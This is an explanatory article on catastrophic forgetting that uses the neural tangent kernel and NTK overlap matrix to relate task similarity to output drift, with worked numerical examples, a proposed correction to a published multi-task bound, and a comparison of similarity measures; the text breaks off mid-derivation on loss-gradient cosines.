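# Task Similarity, Neural Tangent Kernel Overlap and Catastrophic Forgetting

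## What are catastrophic forgetting and the neural tangent kernel?

Catastrophic forgetting is a drop in a neural network's performance on an earlier task when it trains on a later one. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989, and it still affects very different kinds of networks. In *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting*, Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues (2026) trained three networks on one task after another: a small network on four robot-arm skills, an image classifier on four groups of object classes, and the language model GPT-2 on English, mathematics, code and German text. In all three, the loss (the measure of error that training lowers) on earlier tasks rose as the network learned later ones.

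How much a network forgets when it learns a new task depends on how that task relates to the old one. *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (Doan, Bennani and colleagues, 2021) concludes that the impact of forgetting "increases as two tasks increasingly align". It measures alignment using the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a function that gives how far a training step on one input moves the network's output on another. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) reports the most forgetting at intermediate similarity, though it acknowledges that "one might expect forgetting to decrease with increasing task similarity". Most people would guess the same, because a network that can tell cats from dogs already has much of what it needs to tell wolves from foxes, so learning the second task should leave the first more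 or less intact.

The rationale for Doan and colleagues' claim is that similar tasks depend on the same combinations of weights, so the weight changes that teach the second task also change the outputs on the first. Much of the disagreement is about whether those changes in output do any harm.

### Two tasks and one network

A network is a function f(x; w) of an input x and a long list w of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training on task A starts from weights w₀, uses inputs X_A and targets y_A, and ends at weights w_A. Training then continues from w_A on task B's data alone, X_B and y_B, and ends at w_B. The network's output is f_A(x) after task A and f_B(x) after task B. A single real-valued output is enough for most of the theory. Because the loss in the second stage includes only task B's examples, it does not penalize changes to the network's outputs on task A's inputs.

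How much a network forgets depends a good deal on its output layer. In a "multi-headed" network, each task has its own output units and shares only the layers below. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) describes this as the typical architecture when the network is told which task each test input belongs to. A network with one shared output layer can work without being told the task, but it often faces a harder problem. The Split MNIST benchmark, for example, divides the ten handwritten digits into five pairs. With separate output layers, the network only has to choose between the two digits of a known pair, but in the hardest version of the benchmark it must choose among all ten, as *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) explains. Training a completely separate network for each task avoids forgetting altogether.

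Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, compared shared and separate output layers in networks with no protection against forgetting. On Split MNIST, accuracy on a task fell by an average of 99.6 percentage points with a shared output layer and 9.4 with separate ones. On Split CIFAR-10, which divides a set of small photographs in the same way, accuracy fell by 85.8 and 16.7 points, respectively.

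When tasks share an output layer, some of the forgetting is confusion between old and new answers. Hidekel and Raviv also trained a network on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9, using elastic weight consolidation, a method that penalises changes to weights that mattered for the earlier task. Afterwards the network classified only 1.3% of the old digits correctly, because it labelled nearly all of them as new digits. When the researchers restricted the choice to the old digits, it got 84.4% right. The network could still mostly tell the old digits apart, but it scored the new digits higher. A finding about task similarity from one kind of output layer therefore may not apply to the other.

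### Three ways to count forgetting

The most basic quantity is drift, the change in the network's outputs on task A's inputs during training on task B:

δ_A = f_B(X_A) − f_A(X_A).

Doan and colleagues define forgetting as the squared length of this vector, ‖δ_A‖². Others measure it as the rise in task A's loss, L_A(w_B) − L_A(w_A). Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2025), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, distinguish the rise on training examples from the rise on new examples. Experimenters mostly report the drop in accuracy. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, prefer the relative drop, because the raw drop depends on how well the network had first learned the task.

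One of these measures can show forgetting while another shows improvement. Suppose the correct output for some input is 1, the network gives 0.6 after task A, and training on task B pushes it to 0.9. The drift is 0.3, which Doan and colleagues would count as 0.09 of forgetting, but the squared error has fallen from 0.16 to 0.01, so training on task B has improved performance on task A.

In general, let e_A = f_A(X_A) − y_A be the error that remains after task A, and take half the squared error as the loss. The rise in loss is then

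½‖e_A + δ_A‖² − ½‖e_A‖² = e_Aᵀδ_A + ½‖δ_A‖².

The term e_Aᵀδ_A is negative when the drift opposes the existing error, and it can outweigh half the squared drift, in which case the loss falls. If the network fitted task A exactly, e_A is zero and the loss rises by half the squared drift, so any drift makes the loss worse. An exact fit is a reasonable assumption for the training examples of a large network, but a weaker one for test examples, on which some error nearly always remains. The definition of Doan and colleagues uses task A's test set.

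Accuracy changes only when an output crosses a decision boundary. Suppose a classifier answers "cat" whenever its output exceeds 0.5. For an image of a cat, a fall in output from 1.0 to 0.6 doesn't affect accuracy, while a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 makes the answer wrong. A theorem about squared drift and an experiment on accuracy can therefore reach different conclusions even if both are correct.

### From one gradient step to the kernel

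To see where drift comes from, let the network take one training step on a single example (x′, y′) with loss ½(y′ − f(x′; w))². The gradient ∇f(x′; w) lists how fast the output on x′ changes with each weight. Gradient descent with step size η changes the weights by

w_new − w = η (y′ − f(x′; w)) ∇f(x′; w).

Now take any other input x. For a small step, its output changes by about the gradient at x times the change in the weights:

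f(x; w_new) − f(x; w) ≈ ∇f(x; w) · (w_new − w) = η k(x, x′) (y′ − f(x′; w)),

where k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w) · ∇f(x′; w). This inner product is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced. The gradient ∇f(x; w) acts as a feature vector for the input x, and its entries are the tangent features.

For example, the model f(x; w) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has two weights. Its gradient with respect to the weights is the input, so its kernel is the inner product of two inputs. One gradient step on x′ = (1, 0), with an error of 1 and a step size of 0.1, raises the output on x′ by 0.1. It also raises the output on (0.8, 0.6) by 0.08, even though the model wasn't trained on that input. The output on (0, 1) doesn't change, and the output on (−1, 0) falls by 0.1.

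*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same decomposition to language models to work out how training on one prompt changes the predictions for another. Here the kernel is a matrix with a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary, and another factor converts changes in the raw scores into changes in log-probabilities.

The tangent features of task A's inputs form the rows of a matrix Φ_A, and those of task B's inputs form the rows of Φ_B. The cross-task kernel is K_AB = Φ_A Φ_Bᵀ, with one entry for each pair of an A input and a B input. K_AA and K_BB are the corresponding within-task kernels. A small step on task B changes task A's outputs by η K_AB times the current errors on task B. The results so far require small steps and a kernel computed at the current weights, but no special kind of network.

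The kernel also explains part of the gap between shared and separate output layers. It is a sum over all the weights, including the readout, the final weights that turn features into outputs. If task A has its own readout, task B's outputs do not depend on it, so it contributes nothing to K_AB and all the interference must come through the layers below.

### When the kernel stays fixed

Following a real network through training with this formula is hard, because the weights change and the gradients change with them. The usual way out is to replace the network by its linearisation around the starting weights:

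f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀).

This model is linear in the weights but still nonlinear in the input. Its tangent features never change, so its kernel stays fixed too. The approximation is exact when we train only the readout, which is a common way to adapt a large pretrained model.

When all of a network's weights are trained, the linear approximation is justified if the network is very wide. Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel of a finite network is random at the start and varies during training, but that in the limit of infinitely wide layers it converges to a fixed function and stays there. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that, with squared loss and a learning rate below a certain threshold, the gap between a network of width n and its linearisation is of order 1/√n throughout training, so quadrupling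 the width roughly halves the bound. Each weight in a very wide network moves too little to alter the gradients much, but together these small movements change the output substantially.

In their 2019 experiments, the agreement was close even for a residual network with 1,024 channels on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. But the gap grew with dataset size, and under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, it could become much larger late in training.

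More recent work on fine-tuning language models gives mixed evidence on whether the kernel stays constant. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, showed that penalising distance from the pretrained weights keeps the model close to its linearisation, and noted that without the penalty it does not always stay close. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel changes during fine-tuning but its directional structure remains stable. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites a similar finding from 2024, that the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly constant. This stability is weaker than the theory assumes, but it may be enough to predict which old outputs will change most, though probably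 not by how much.

Theories of forgetting also differ in where they linearise the network. Doan and colleagues use the features at the starting point w₀ for both tasks. Hidekel and Raviv compute them at w_A, which accounts for how training on task A changed the features but still assumes that training on task B doesn't change them.

### Lazy training and feature learning

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave the name "lazy training" to the case where a model behaves like its linearisation until training stops. They also showed that width is not the essential ingredient. Take almost any model whose initial output is near zero and multiply its output by a large constant α. A very small movement of the weights is now enough to reach the targets, and over so small a movement the gradients hardly change. For squared loss, lazy behaviour follows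 when

‖f(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²f(w₀)‖ / ‖Df(w₀)‖²

is much smaller than 1. Here Df is the first derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights and D²f the second, so the ratio compares the curvature of the model, over the distance it has to travel, with its slope.

The alternative is feature learning, in which the weights move far enough to change the network's internal features and with them the kernel. Chizat and colleagues trained networks on data from a target function of three neurons. An ordinary small network turned its weights towards the three relevant directions, while a lazy one fitted the same training data with hardly any weight movement and did worse on new data. The convolutional networks they tested on image recognition also performed worse as they became lazier. In 2025, Graldi and colleagues likewise found that more feature learning gave a lower test error in residual networks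 trained on all of CIFAR-10 at once.

Networks usually learn a single task best outside the regime that makes the mathematics tractable. Graldi and colleagues state that the theory of Doan and colleagues does not extend to feature learning, where K_AB changes during training.

### Kernel regression and the singular value decomposition

In the lazy regime it is possible to write down the end of training on task B without simulating the steps. A linear model with squared loss has a closed-form solution, and for the linearised network this solution is kernel regression, which predicts the output on a new input from its kernel values with the training inputs. Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, applied it to tasks in sequence. Define the residual

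r_B = y_B − f_A(X_B),

the part of task B's targets that the network does not yet predict after task A. Then for any input x,

f_B(x) = f_A(x) + k(x, X_B) (K_BB + λI)⁻¹ r_B.

Here k(x, X_B) is the row of kernel values between x and task B's inputs, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on moving away from w_A. Hidekel and Raviv define the residual with the opposite sign, so their version has a minus. The inverse matrix accounts for how training on each of task B's inputs also changes the outputs on the others. With a single training input x′ and no penalty, the output on x changes by k(x, x′)/k(x′, x′) times the residual. In the two-weight example above, full training on (1, 0) raises its output by 1 and the output on (0.8, 0.6) by 0.8.

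The other tool is the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength. For task A's tangent features it reads

Φ_A = U_A Σ_A V_Aᵀ.

The columns of V_A are perpendicular unit vectors in weight space, and the columns of U_A are the matching patterns of change across task A's outputs. The diagonal matrix Σ_A holds the singular values, which measure how strongly a step along each weight direction changes those outputs.

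Suppose task A has two inputs, with tangent features (3, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The singular values are 3 and 1, and V_A contains the first two axes. Moving the weights by 0.1 along the first axis changes the output on the first input by 0.3. The same movement along the second axis changes the output on the second input by 0.1, and along the third axis it changes neither output. An overparameterized network, one with more weights than it needs to fit its training data, has many directions like the third, and training on task B can use them without causing any drift on task A. The NTK overlap matrix, V_Aᵀ V_B, measures how much task B's directions, the columns of V_B, overlap with those in V_A.

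## How does the NTK overlap matrix link task similarity to forgetting?

In the lazy regime, the drift on task A has an exact formula with the overlap matrix O = V_Aᵀ V_B as a factor. For two tasks, deriving it takes a few lines of linear algebra. Doan and colleagues derived the formula for a network trained on any number of tasks in sequence, then used it to bound the squared drift from above. This bound is the basis of their theoretical argument that forgetting grows as tasks align.

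### The weight change that fits task B

Let Δw = w − w_A be the change in the weights since the end of task A. The linearised network's outputs on task B's inputs are f_A(X_B) + Φ_B Δw, so its error on task B is Φ_B Δw − r_B. Training minimises

½‖Φ_B Δw − r_B‖² + ½λ‖Δw‖².

The first term is the squared error on task B, and the second is the ridge penalty on moving away from w_A. Doan and colleagues call λ a "weight decay regularizer", which usually means a penalty on distance from zero, but they take their formula from Bennani and colleagues, who penalize distance from the previous task's weights. Ordinary weight decay would shrink the weights that task A depends on, and so cause drift even if the network already fitted task B perfectly.

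At the minimum the gradient is zero, which gives

(Φ_Bᵀ Φ_B + λI) Δw = Φ_Bᵀ r_B.

The matrix on the left has a row and a column for every weight, so inverting it is impractical for a network with millions of them. Hidekel and Raviv get round this with the push-through identity. Multiplying out both sides confirms that

(Φ_Bᵀ Φ_B + λI) Φ_Bᵀ = Φ_Bᵀ (Φ_B Φ_Bᵀ + λI),

and since Φ_B Φ_Bᵀ is K_BB, the solution is

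Δw = Φ_Bᵀ (K_BB + λI)⁻¹ r_B.

The matrix to invert now has only one row per task B training example. The solution is also a weighted sum of task B's tangent features, so training on task B moves the weights only within the subspace those features span. If λ is zero, many weight changes may fit task B equally well, and gradient descent from w_A with a small enough step size converges to the shortest of them. The formula still holds in this case, with a pseudoinverse in place of the inverse if K_BB is not invertible.

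Multiplying the weight change by task A's tangent features gives the drift, which is the kernel regression formula for task A's inputs:

δ_A = Φ_A Δw = K_AB (K_BB + λI)⁻¹ r_B.

Every term on the right-hand side is available before training on task B begins, so Hidekel and Raviv use the formula to forecast the drift on each of task A's inputs. For squared loss, the forecast is exact if only the readout trains and approximate if all layers train.

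### The factors of the drift

The overlap matrix appears when singular value decompositions replace the tangent features. With Φ_A = U_A Σ_A V_Aᵀ and Φ_B = U_B Σ_B V_Bᵀ, the two kernels are

K_AB = U_A Σ_A V_Aᵀ V_B Σ_B U_Bᵀ and K_BB = U_B Σ_B² U_Bᵀ.

Substituting them into the drift formula gives the two-task case of Doan and colleagues' theorem:

δ_A = U_A Σ_A O M_B r_B, where M_B = Σ_B (Σ_B² + λI)⁻¹ U_Bᵀ.

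The product is easiest to follow from right to left. If the residual r_B is zero, the weights do not move and there is no drift.

The matrix M_B converts the residual into movement of the weights. It splits the residual into task B's output patterns, the columns of U_B, and gives the distance the weights must move along the matching direction in V_B to produce each one. The weight change is Δw = V_B M_B r_B. Since the columns of V_B are perpendicular unit vectors, ‖M_B r_B‖ equals ‖w_B − w_A‖, the distance the weights move during training on task B.

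The overlap matrix O re-expresses this movement in terms of task A's directions. Its entry in row i and column j is the cosine of the angle between task A's i-th direction and task B's j-th. This step removes any part of the movement perpendicular to all of task A's directions.

The diagonal matrix Σ_A then multiplies each remaining component by how sensitive task A's outputs are to it. Finally, U_A distributes the result over task A's individual inputs without changing the vector's length, so the squared drift is ‖Σ_A O M_B r_B‖².

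In a network with a single output, O depends on the network and the two tasks' inputs, but not on task B's targets. Two versions of task B with the same images and opposite labels therefore have the same overlap with task A and differ only in r_B. In classification, however, Doan and colleagues use the output unit for each example's correct class, so the labels affect which gradients enter the matrix.

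Suppose task A has the same tangent features as before, (3, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Task B has a single input with tangent feature (0.6, 0, 0.8) and a residual of 1, and λ is zero. Task B's feature has length 1, so the weights move by (0.6, 0, 0.8). The overlap matrix has entries 0.6 and 0, because task B's direction has a cosine of 0.6 with task A's first direction and is perpendicular to the second. The first output of task A therefore changes by 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, the second does not change, and the squared drift is 3.24. The movement of 0.8 along the third axis does not affect task A.

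### Why weak directions in task B can cause large drift

For a direction in which task B's features have singular value s, M_B multiplies the residual by

s / (s² + λ).

When λ is zero, this factor is 1/s, so it is largest for the weakest directions. If task B's outputs barely respond to a weight direction, the weights have to move a long way along it to correct a given error. If task A's outputs are much more sensitive to the same direction, this movement changes them far more than it changes task B's outputs.

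Suppose task B has one input with tangent feature (1, 0, 0) and a residual of 0.5. The weights move by 0.5 along the first axis, and the first output of task A in the example above changes by 1.5. If task B's feature is instead (0.1, 0, 0), with the same residual, the overlap is still complete, but the weights have to move by 5 and task A's output changes by 15.

A ridge penalty limits this effect. The factor s/(s² + λ) peaks at 1/(2√λ) when s = √λ, and falls towards zero for much weaker directions. With λ = 0.01, the weights in the second case move by 2.5 instead of 5, and the drift is 7.5 instead of 15, but task B's output covers only half the distance to its target.

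Stopping early has a similar effect, because gradient descent learns weak directions slowly. In the analysis of Bennani and colleagues, each step of size η shrinks the error along a direction by a factor of 1 − ηs². With η = 0.1, a hundred steps remove almost all of the error in a direction with s = 1, but less than a tenth of it when s = 0.1. Drift through weak directions tends to arrive late in training, so a network that trains on task B for a limited time may not reach the full drift in the formula.

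### Principal angles

The overlap matrix can have thousands of entries, and their values depend on the choice of basis for each subspace. Principal angles summarise it in a way that does not. Zhu and Knyazev (2012), in *Angles between subspaces and their tangents*, trace the idea to Jordan in 1875, and define the angles one at a time. The first, θ₁, is the smallest angle between any unit vector in one subspace and any unit vector in the other, measured so that it never exceeds 90 degrees:

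cos θ₁ = max |aᵀb|, over unit vectors a in task A's subspace and b in task B's.

Each later angle comes from solving the same problem among vectors perpendicular to those already found, until the smaller subspace has no directions left.

The angles can be computed from O without searching for these vectors. Any unit vector in task A's subspace has the form V_A p, and any unit vector in task B's has the form V_B q, where p and q have length 1. Their inner product is pᵀ O q, and its maximum is the largest singular value of O. So cos θ₁ equals the spectral norm of O, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The other singular values are the cosines of the remaining angles.

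Two subspaces can have a small first principal angle and still be far apart in other directions. A floor and a wall, for example, are perpendicular but share the line where they meet, so their first principal angle is zero and their second is 90 degrees. If the dimensions of the two subspaces add up to more than the number of weights, the subspaces must share at least a line, and cos θ₁ is 1 whatever the tasks are. So cos θ₁ can distinguish between tasks only if the network has enough weights for the amount of data.

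The value also depends on how many examples are used to compute it. Adding examples to either task can enlarge its subspace but cannot shrink it, so cos θ₁ rises or stays the same. Doan and colleagues used 250 examples per task to compute the matrix in their 2021 experiments. A larger sample from the same tasks could give a higher overlap without changing the amount of forgetting.

The overlap between two tasks is the same in either order because, as Zhu and Knyazev note, principal angles are symmetric. Forgetting, however, can depend on which task is learned first. Suppose one task has the single tangent feature (3, 0), the other has (1, 0), and whichever comes second has a residual of 1. If the task with the stronger feature comes first, learning the other moves the weights by 1 and causes the first task's output to drift by 3. In the reverse order, the weights move by 1/3 and the earlier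 task's output drifts by 1/3. The squared drift is 9 in one order and 1/9 in the other, although cos θ₁ is 1 in both. Any effect of task order must therefore come from the other factors in the formula.

### The bound for two tasks

The bound follows by replacing two of the matrices with the most that they can stretch a vector. Σ_A can lengthen a vector by at most its largest entry, σ_A,1, and O by at most cos θ₁. Therefore

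‖δ_A‖² ≤ σ²_A,1 · cos²θ₁ · ‖M_B r_B‖².

The drift is at most the product of the greatest sensitivity of task A's outputs (σ_A,1), the cosine of the first principal angle (cos θ₁), and the distance the weights travel (‖M_B r_B‖). The theorem supports the claim that "forgetting grows with similarity" only in the sense that this upper bound increases with cos θ₁ when the other two factors stay fixed.

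Doan and colleagues write in one passage that high overlap "implies high forgetting" and refer elsewhere to a "high risk of forgetting". Only the weaker claim follows from their bound, because a higher upper limit on drift does not imply that the drift itself is larger. Their evidence that actual forgetting rises with overlap comes from an experiment with rotated digits.

The bound is more informative when the overlap is low. If cos θ₁ is zero, there is no drift on the inputs used to compute it, however far the weights move. If cos θ₁ is 0.1, the squared drift is at most 1% of the bound for complete overlap with the same sensitivity and weight movement. Drift in the lazy regime therefore requires some overlap, but overlap alone does not guarantee it.

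### Higher overlap with less drift

Drift can fall as overlap rises, even when the other two factors in the bound do not change. The table below pairs the earlier task A, which has tangent features (3, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with three versions of task B. In each case, λ is zero and the weights move a distance of exactly 1.

| Task B's tangent features | Residual | cos θ₁ | Bound on squared drift | Actual squared drift |
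|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 1 | 0.6 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.8 | 5.76 | 0.64 |
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | 0 and 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 |

The bound nearly triples from the top row to the bottom, while the drift falls to zero. In the second row, task B overlaps more with task A, but along a direction to which task A's outputs are less sensitive. The bound doesn't account for this because it uses task A's greatest sensitivity for every direction. In the third row, the tasks share a direction completely, but the network already gives the right answer on the input that uses it. The weights therefore move only along the third axis, which has no effect on task A. The drift is zero even though the network still has a nonzero residual on task B.

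The claim does hold in some cases, such as when each task has a single input. O is then a single number and the bound becomes an equality, so the squared drift is proportional to cos²θ₁ for a given sensitivity and weight movement.

It also holds on average, in a certain sense, for larger tasks. Suppose the weight change is equally likely to point in any direction within task B's subspace, which has dimension d_B. The mean squared drift is then

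(‖w_B − w_A‖² / d_B) · Σᵢⱼ σ²_A,i O²ᵢⱼ.

Every entry of the overlap matrix now contributes to the expected drift, with a weight that depends on task A's sensitivity, so increasing the magnitude of any entry increases the expected drift. This justifies treating overlap as a risk better than the upper bound does. It also suggests that a weighted sum over the whole matrix would be a better measure than cos θ₁ alone.

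Real residuals are not random, however. Hidekel and Raviv (2026) split the drift into the output patterns of task A, the columns of U_A. The amount of drift in pattern i is

σ_A,i · v_A,iᵀ (w_B − w_A),

where v_A,i is task A's i-th weight direction. On Split MNIST, with 500 output values in all, a single pattern contained 78% of the squared drift on average, and four patterns were enough for 90%. The researchers then put a random residual of the same length into the formula and left the kernels unchanged. About 217 patterns were now necessary to reach 90%. The overlap matrix was the same in both calculations, so the difference came entirely from the direction of the residual. An average over random directions may therefore be a poor guide to the drift between two particular tasks.

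The same formula also gives the lower bound needed to guarantee that high overlap causes high drift. The squared drift is at least σ²_A,min · cos²θ_max · ‖M_B r_B‖², where σ_A,min is task A's smallest nonzero singular value and θ_max is the largest principal angle. This bound requires task B's subspace to have no more dimensions than task A's, since otherwise some parameter changes for task B leave task A's outputs unchanged. It is useful only if every direction of task B lies close to task A's subspace and σ_A,min is not very small. Tangent features usually have a wide range of singular values, so in practice the bound would often be close to zero.

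The assumption that the other factors stay fixed is also strong, because making task B more like task A usually changes the residual as well as the overlap. Bennani and colleagues note that the residual is zero when the tasks are identical.

### Several later tasks

Suppose that m tasks follow task A, numbered k = 1 to m, with task B the first. The total weight change is the sum of the changes for each task. Because the tangent features stay fixed in the lazy regime, the drifts add up too:

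δ_A = Σₖ U_A Σ_A Oₖ Mₖ rₖ.

Here Oₖ = V_Aᵀ Vₖ is the overlap between task A and the k-th later task, and rₖ is the residual, the part of that later task's targets that the network does not predict just before training on it. Each residual depends on everything the network learned earlier, so the terms are not independent.

The drifts from different tasks are vectors, so one can cancel another. For example, a network might have one weight and one input, with an output equal to the weight. Task A has the target 0, the second task has the target 1 for the same input, and the third has the target 0 again. The output moves up by 1 and then down by 1, which leaves no drift on task A. Doan and colleagues note this possibility and count it as transfer between tasks. Forgetting can therefore be smaller at the end of a sequence than halfway through.

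### A correction to the multi-task bound

Drifts can also reinforce one another, and the multi-task bound that Doan and colleagues printed does not allow for this. Their corollary states that

‖δ_A‖² ≤ σ²_A,1 Σₖ cos²θ₁,ₖ · ‖Mₖ rₖ‖²,

where θ₁,ₖ is the first principal angle between task A and the k-th later task. This is false in general. In the one-weight network, let the three targets be 0, 1 and 2. As λ approaches zero, the weight moves by 1 for each of the later tasks, so the drift on task A is 2 and the squared drift is 4. The sensitivity and both cosines are 1, so the printed bound is 1 + 1 = 2. The theorem assumes a positive λ, but a small one makes little difference: with λ = 0.01, the squared drift is about 3.96 and the printed bound about 1.98.

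The error is in the first line of the proof, which replaces the squared norm of a sum by the sum of the squared norms. For two vectors a and b,

‖a + b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + 2aᵀb.

Dropping the last term gives a valid upper bound only if aᵀb is zero or negative. For example, if a and b are the same unit vector, the left-hand side is 4 but the sum of squares is 2.

A factor equal to the number of later tasks repairs the bound, since the squared norm of a sum of m vectors is never more than m times the sum of their squared norms:

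‖δ_A‖² ≤ m σ²_A,1 Σₖ cos²θ₁,ₖ · ‖Mₖ rₖ‖².

For the targets 0, 1 and 2 this gives 4, which matches the actual squared drift. Adding up the individual limits before squaring gives a bound that is at least as tight:

‖δ_A‖² ≤ σ²_A,1 (Σₖ cos θ₁,ₖ · ‖Mₖ rₖ‖)².

If the weights move by 3 for one task and by 1 for the next, with complete overlap and a sensitivity of 1, the printed bound is 10, the bound with the extra factor is 20, and the tighter version is 16. The squared drift is also 16 if both movements are in the same direction.

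The correction does not affect the two-task bound, where m is 1, and the limit still rises with each cosine. But the numerical difference can be large in long sequences. Doan and colleagues' rotated-digit benchmark has 15 tasks, 14 of them after the first, so the safe factor is 14. Each of those 14 tasks rotates the images 5 degrees further than the one before. When a sequence changes steadily in one direction, successive drifts could plausibly reinforce each other, and the printed bound does not cover that case. Doan and colleagues' bounds for training methods that project away the overlap have the same form and need the same factor.

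The earlier paper by Bennani and colleagues contains a similar slip in a proof that bounds the training loss on old tasks. It matters even with two tasks, because the step also drops the product of the drift and the error that remains after task A. In the one-weight network with λ = 1 and a starting weight of 0, training on task A's target of 1 stops at 0.5, which leaves an error of −0.5. If task B's target is −1, the output then drifts by −0.75. The squared error on task A is then 1.25² = 1.5625, but the squares of the remaining error and the drift add up to 0.8125.

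## How else can the similarity of two tasks be measured?

Doan and colleagues' bound reduces similarity to one number, the cosine of the first principal angle. Other researchers average over all the angles, measure the size of the cross-task kernel, compare loss gradients, or use quantities that do not involve the kernel. These measures can rank the same pairs of tasks in opposite orders, so forgetting may grow with similarity under one measure but not under another.

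### The largest cosine and the average

The largest principal cosine, cos θ₁, is the spectral norm of the overlap matrix O. The mean squared cosine counts every angle equally:

(1/r) Σᵢ cos²θᵢ = ‖O‖²_F / r.

Here r is the dimension of the smaller subspace, and ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (Störk, 2026) uses this average to compare each new task with earlier ones, after reducing each task to its r strongest feature directions.

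The largest cosine and the mean squared cosine can rank two pairs of tasks in opposite orders. Suppose two 100-dimensional subspaces share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular. Their largest cosine is 1, but their mean squared cosine is 0.01. If instead every principal angle between the subspaces is 60 degrees, the largest cosine is 0.5 and the mean squared cosine is 0.25.

Which pair forgets more depends on task B's residual. Suppose task A's outputs are equally sensitive to all of its directions, with every singular value equal to 1, and training on task B moves the weights by a distance of 1. When all the angles are 60 degrees, the squared drift is 0.25 whichever direction the weights move. When the subspaces share a single direction, the squared drift ranges from 0 to 1. It averages 0.01 over random directions but reaches 1 if the residual moves the weights along the shared direction.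 The largest cosine therefore describes the worst case, and the mean squared cosine describes the average case.

Störk's simulations illustrate the average. Störk used 24 fixed features and pairs of tasks that disagreed on their shared directions, and varied the fraction of directions the tasks shared. Forgetting rose from 0 to 2.0 in proportion to this fraction. The largest cosine, by contrast, would have been 1 whenever the tasks shared at least one direction.

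### The size of the cross-task kernel

Principal angles ignore how strongly the outputs respond to each direction. The Frobenius norm of the cross-task kernel includes this:

‖K_AB‖²_F = Σᵢⱼ σ²_A,i O²ᵢⱼ σ²_B,j,

where σ_A,i and σ_B,j are the singular values of the two tasks' tangent features. It has a simple interpretation for a single gradient step, which changes task A's outputs by η K_AB r_B. If the residual points in a random direction, the mean squared drift is η²‖K_AB‖²_F ‖r_B‖² / n_B, where n_B is the number of task B examples.

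The kernel norm can be misleading about full training, because a large σ_B makes the first step bigger but reduces the total distance the weights must move. In the earlier weak-direction example, shrinking task B's feature from (1, 0, 0) to (0.1, 0, 0) raised the drift from 1.5 to 15 but cut the kernel norm from 3 to 0.3. The kernel norm is safest for comparing tasks that have features of similar strength and the same number of examples. Hidekel and Raviv found that it ranked task pairs by forgetting much better on Split MNIST than on Split CIFAR-10.

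A simpler measure compares the examples in pairs. If a_i and b_i are the tangent features of the i-th example in each task, the average correlation is

(1/n) Σᵢ |a_i · b_i| / (‖a_i‖ ‖b_i‖).

*The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applies this to permuted MNIST, in which task B consists of task A's digit images with some pixels shuffled. The average correlation fell steadily from very high to very low as more pixels were shuffled, so the number of shuffled pixels is a reasonable stand-in for similarity in tangent features on this benchmark.

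However, the pairing has to be meaningful. If task A's features are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and task B's are the same vectors in reverse order, the average correlation is 0 even though the subspaces are identical. Most pairs of tasks, such as recognising animals and then vehicles, have no natural pairing between their features.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a popular way to compare representations inside neural networks. It starts from two kernel matrices, K and K′, which two representations produce for the same n inputs:

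CKA = ⟨HKH, HK′H⟩ / (‖HKH‖_F ‖HK′H‖_F).

The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. The matrix H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones, subtracts the mean from each representation. A value of 1 means both representations have the same pattern of similarities between inputs, up to an overall scale.

CKA usually compares two representations of the same inputs, so it does not directly measure the distance between tasks. It is typically used to compare a layer's activations on task A's images before and after training on task B. This shows how much the layer changed, but it can only be measured after the training, so it could not have predicted that change.

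Researchers could apply CKA to two tasks with paired examples, but it would measure something different from the overlap matrix. Suppose task A's tangent features are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and task B's are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Each task's own kernel is the identity matrix, so CKA is 1. But the cross-task kernel is zero, so training on task B causes no drift on task A. CKA misses this because it ignores rotations of the feature space, and forgetting in the lazy regime depends on whether the two tasks' features share directions.

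### Loss gradients and the question of sign

None of these measures can distinguish a helpful task B from a harmful one. They indicate how far task A's outputs may move, but not whether they will move towards task A's targets. The norm discards the signs of the entries of K_AB, but even the signs only show whether a task A output will rise or fall when the network raises its output on a task B input. Whether that change helps depends on the remaining error on task A.

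The cosine between the loss gradients includes the errors:

∇L_A · ∇L_B / (‖∇L_A‖ ‖∇L_B‖).

With squared loss, ∇L_A = Φ_Aᵀ e_A and ∇L_B = −Φ_Bᵀ r_B at the weights w_A, so

∇L_A · ∇L_B = −e_Aᵀ K_AB r_B.

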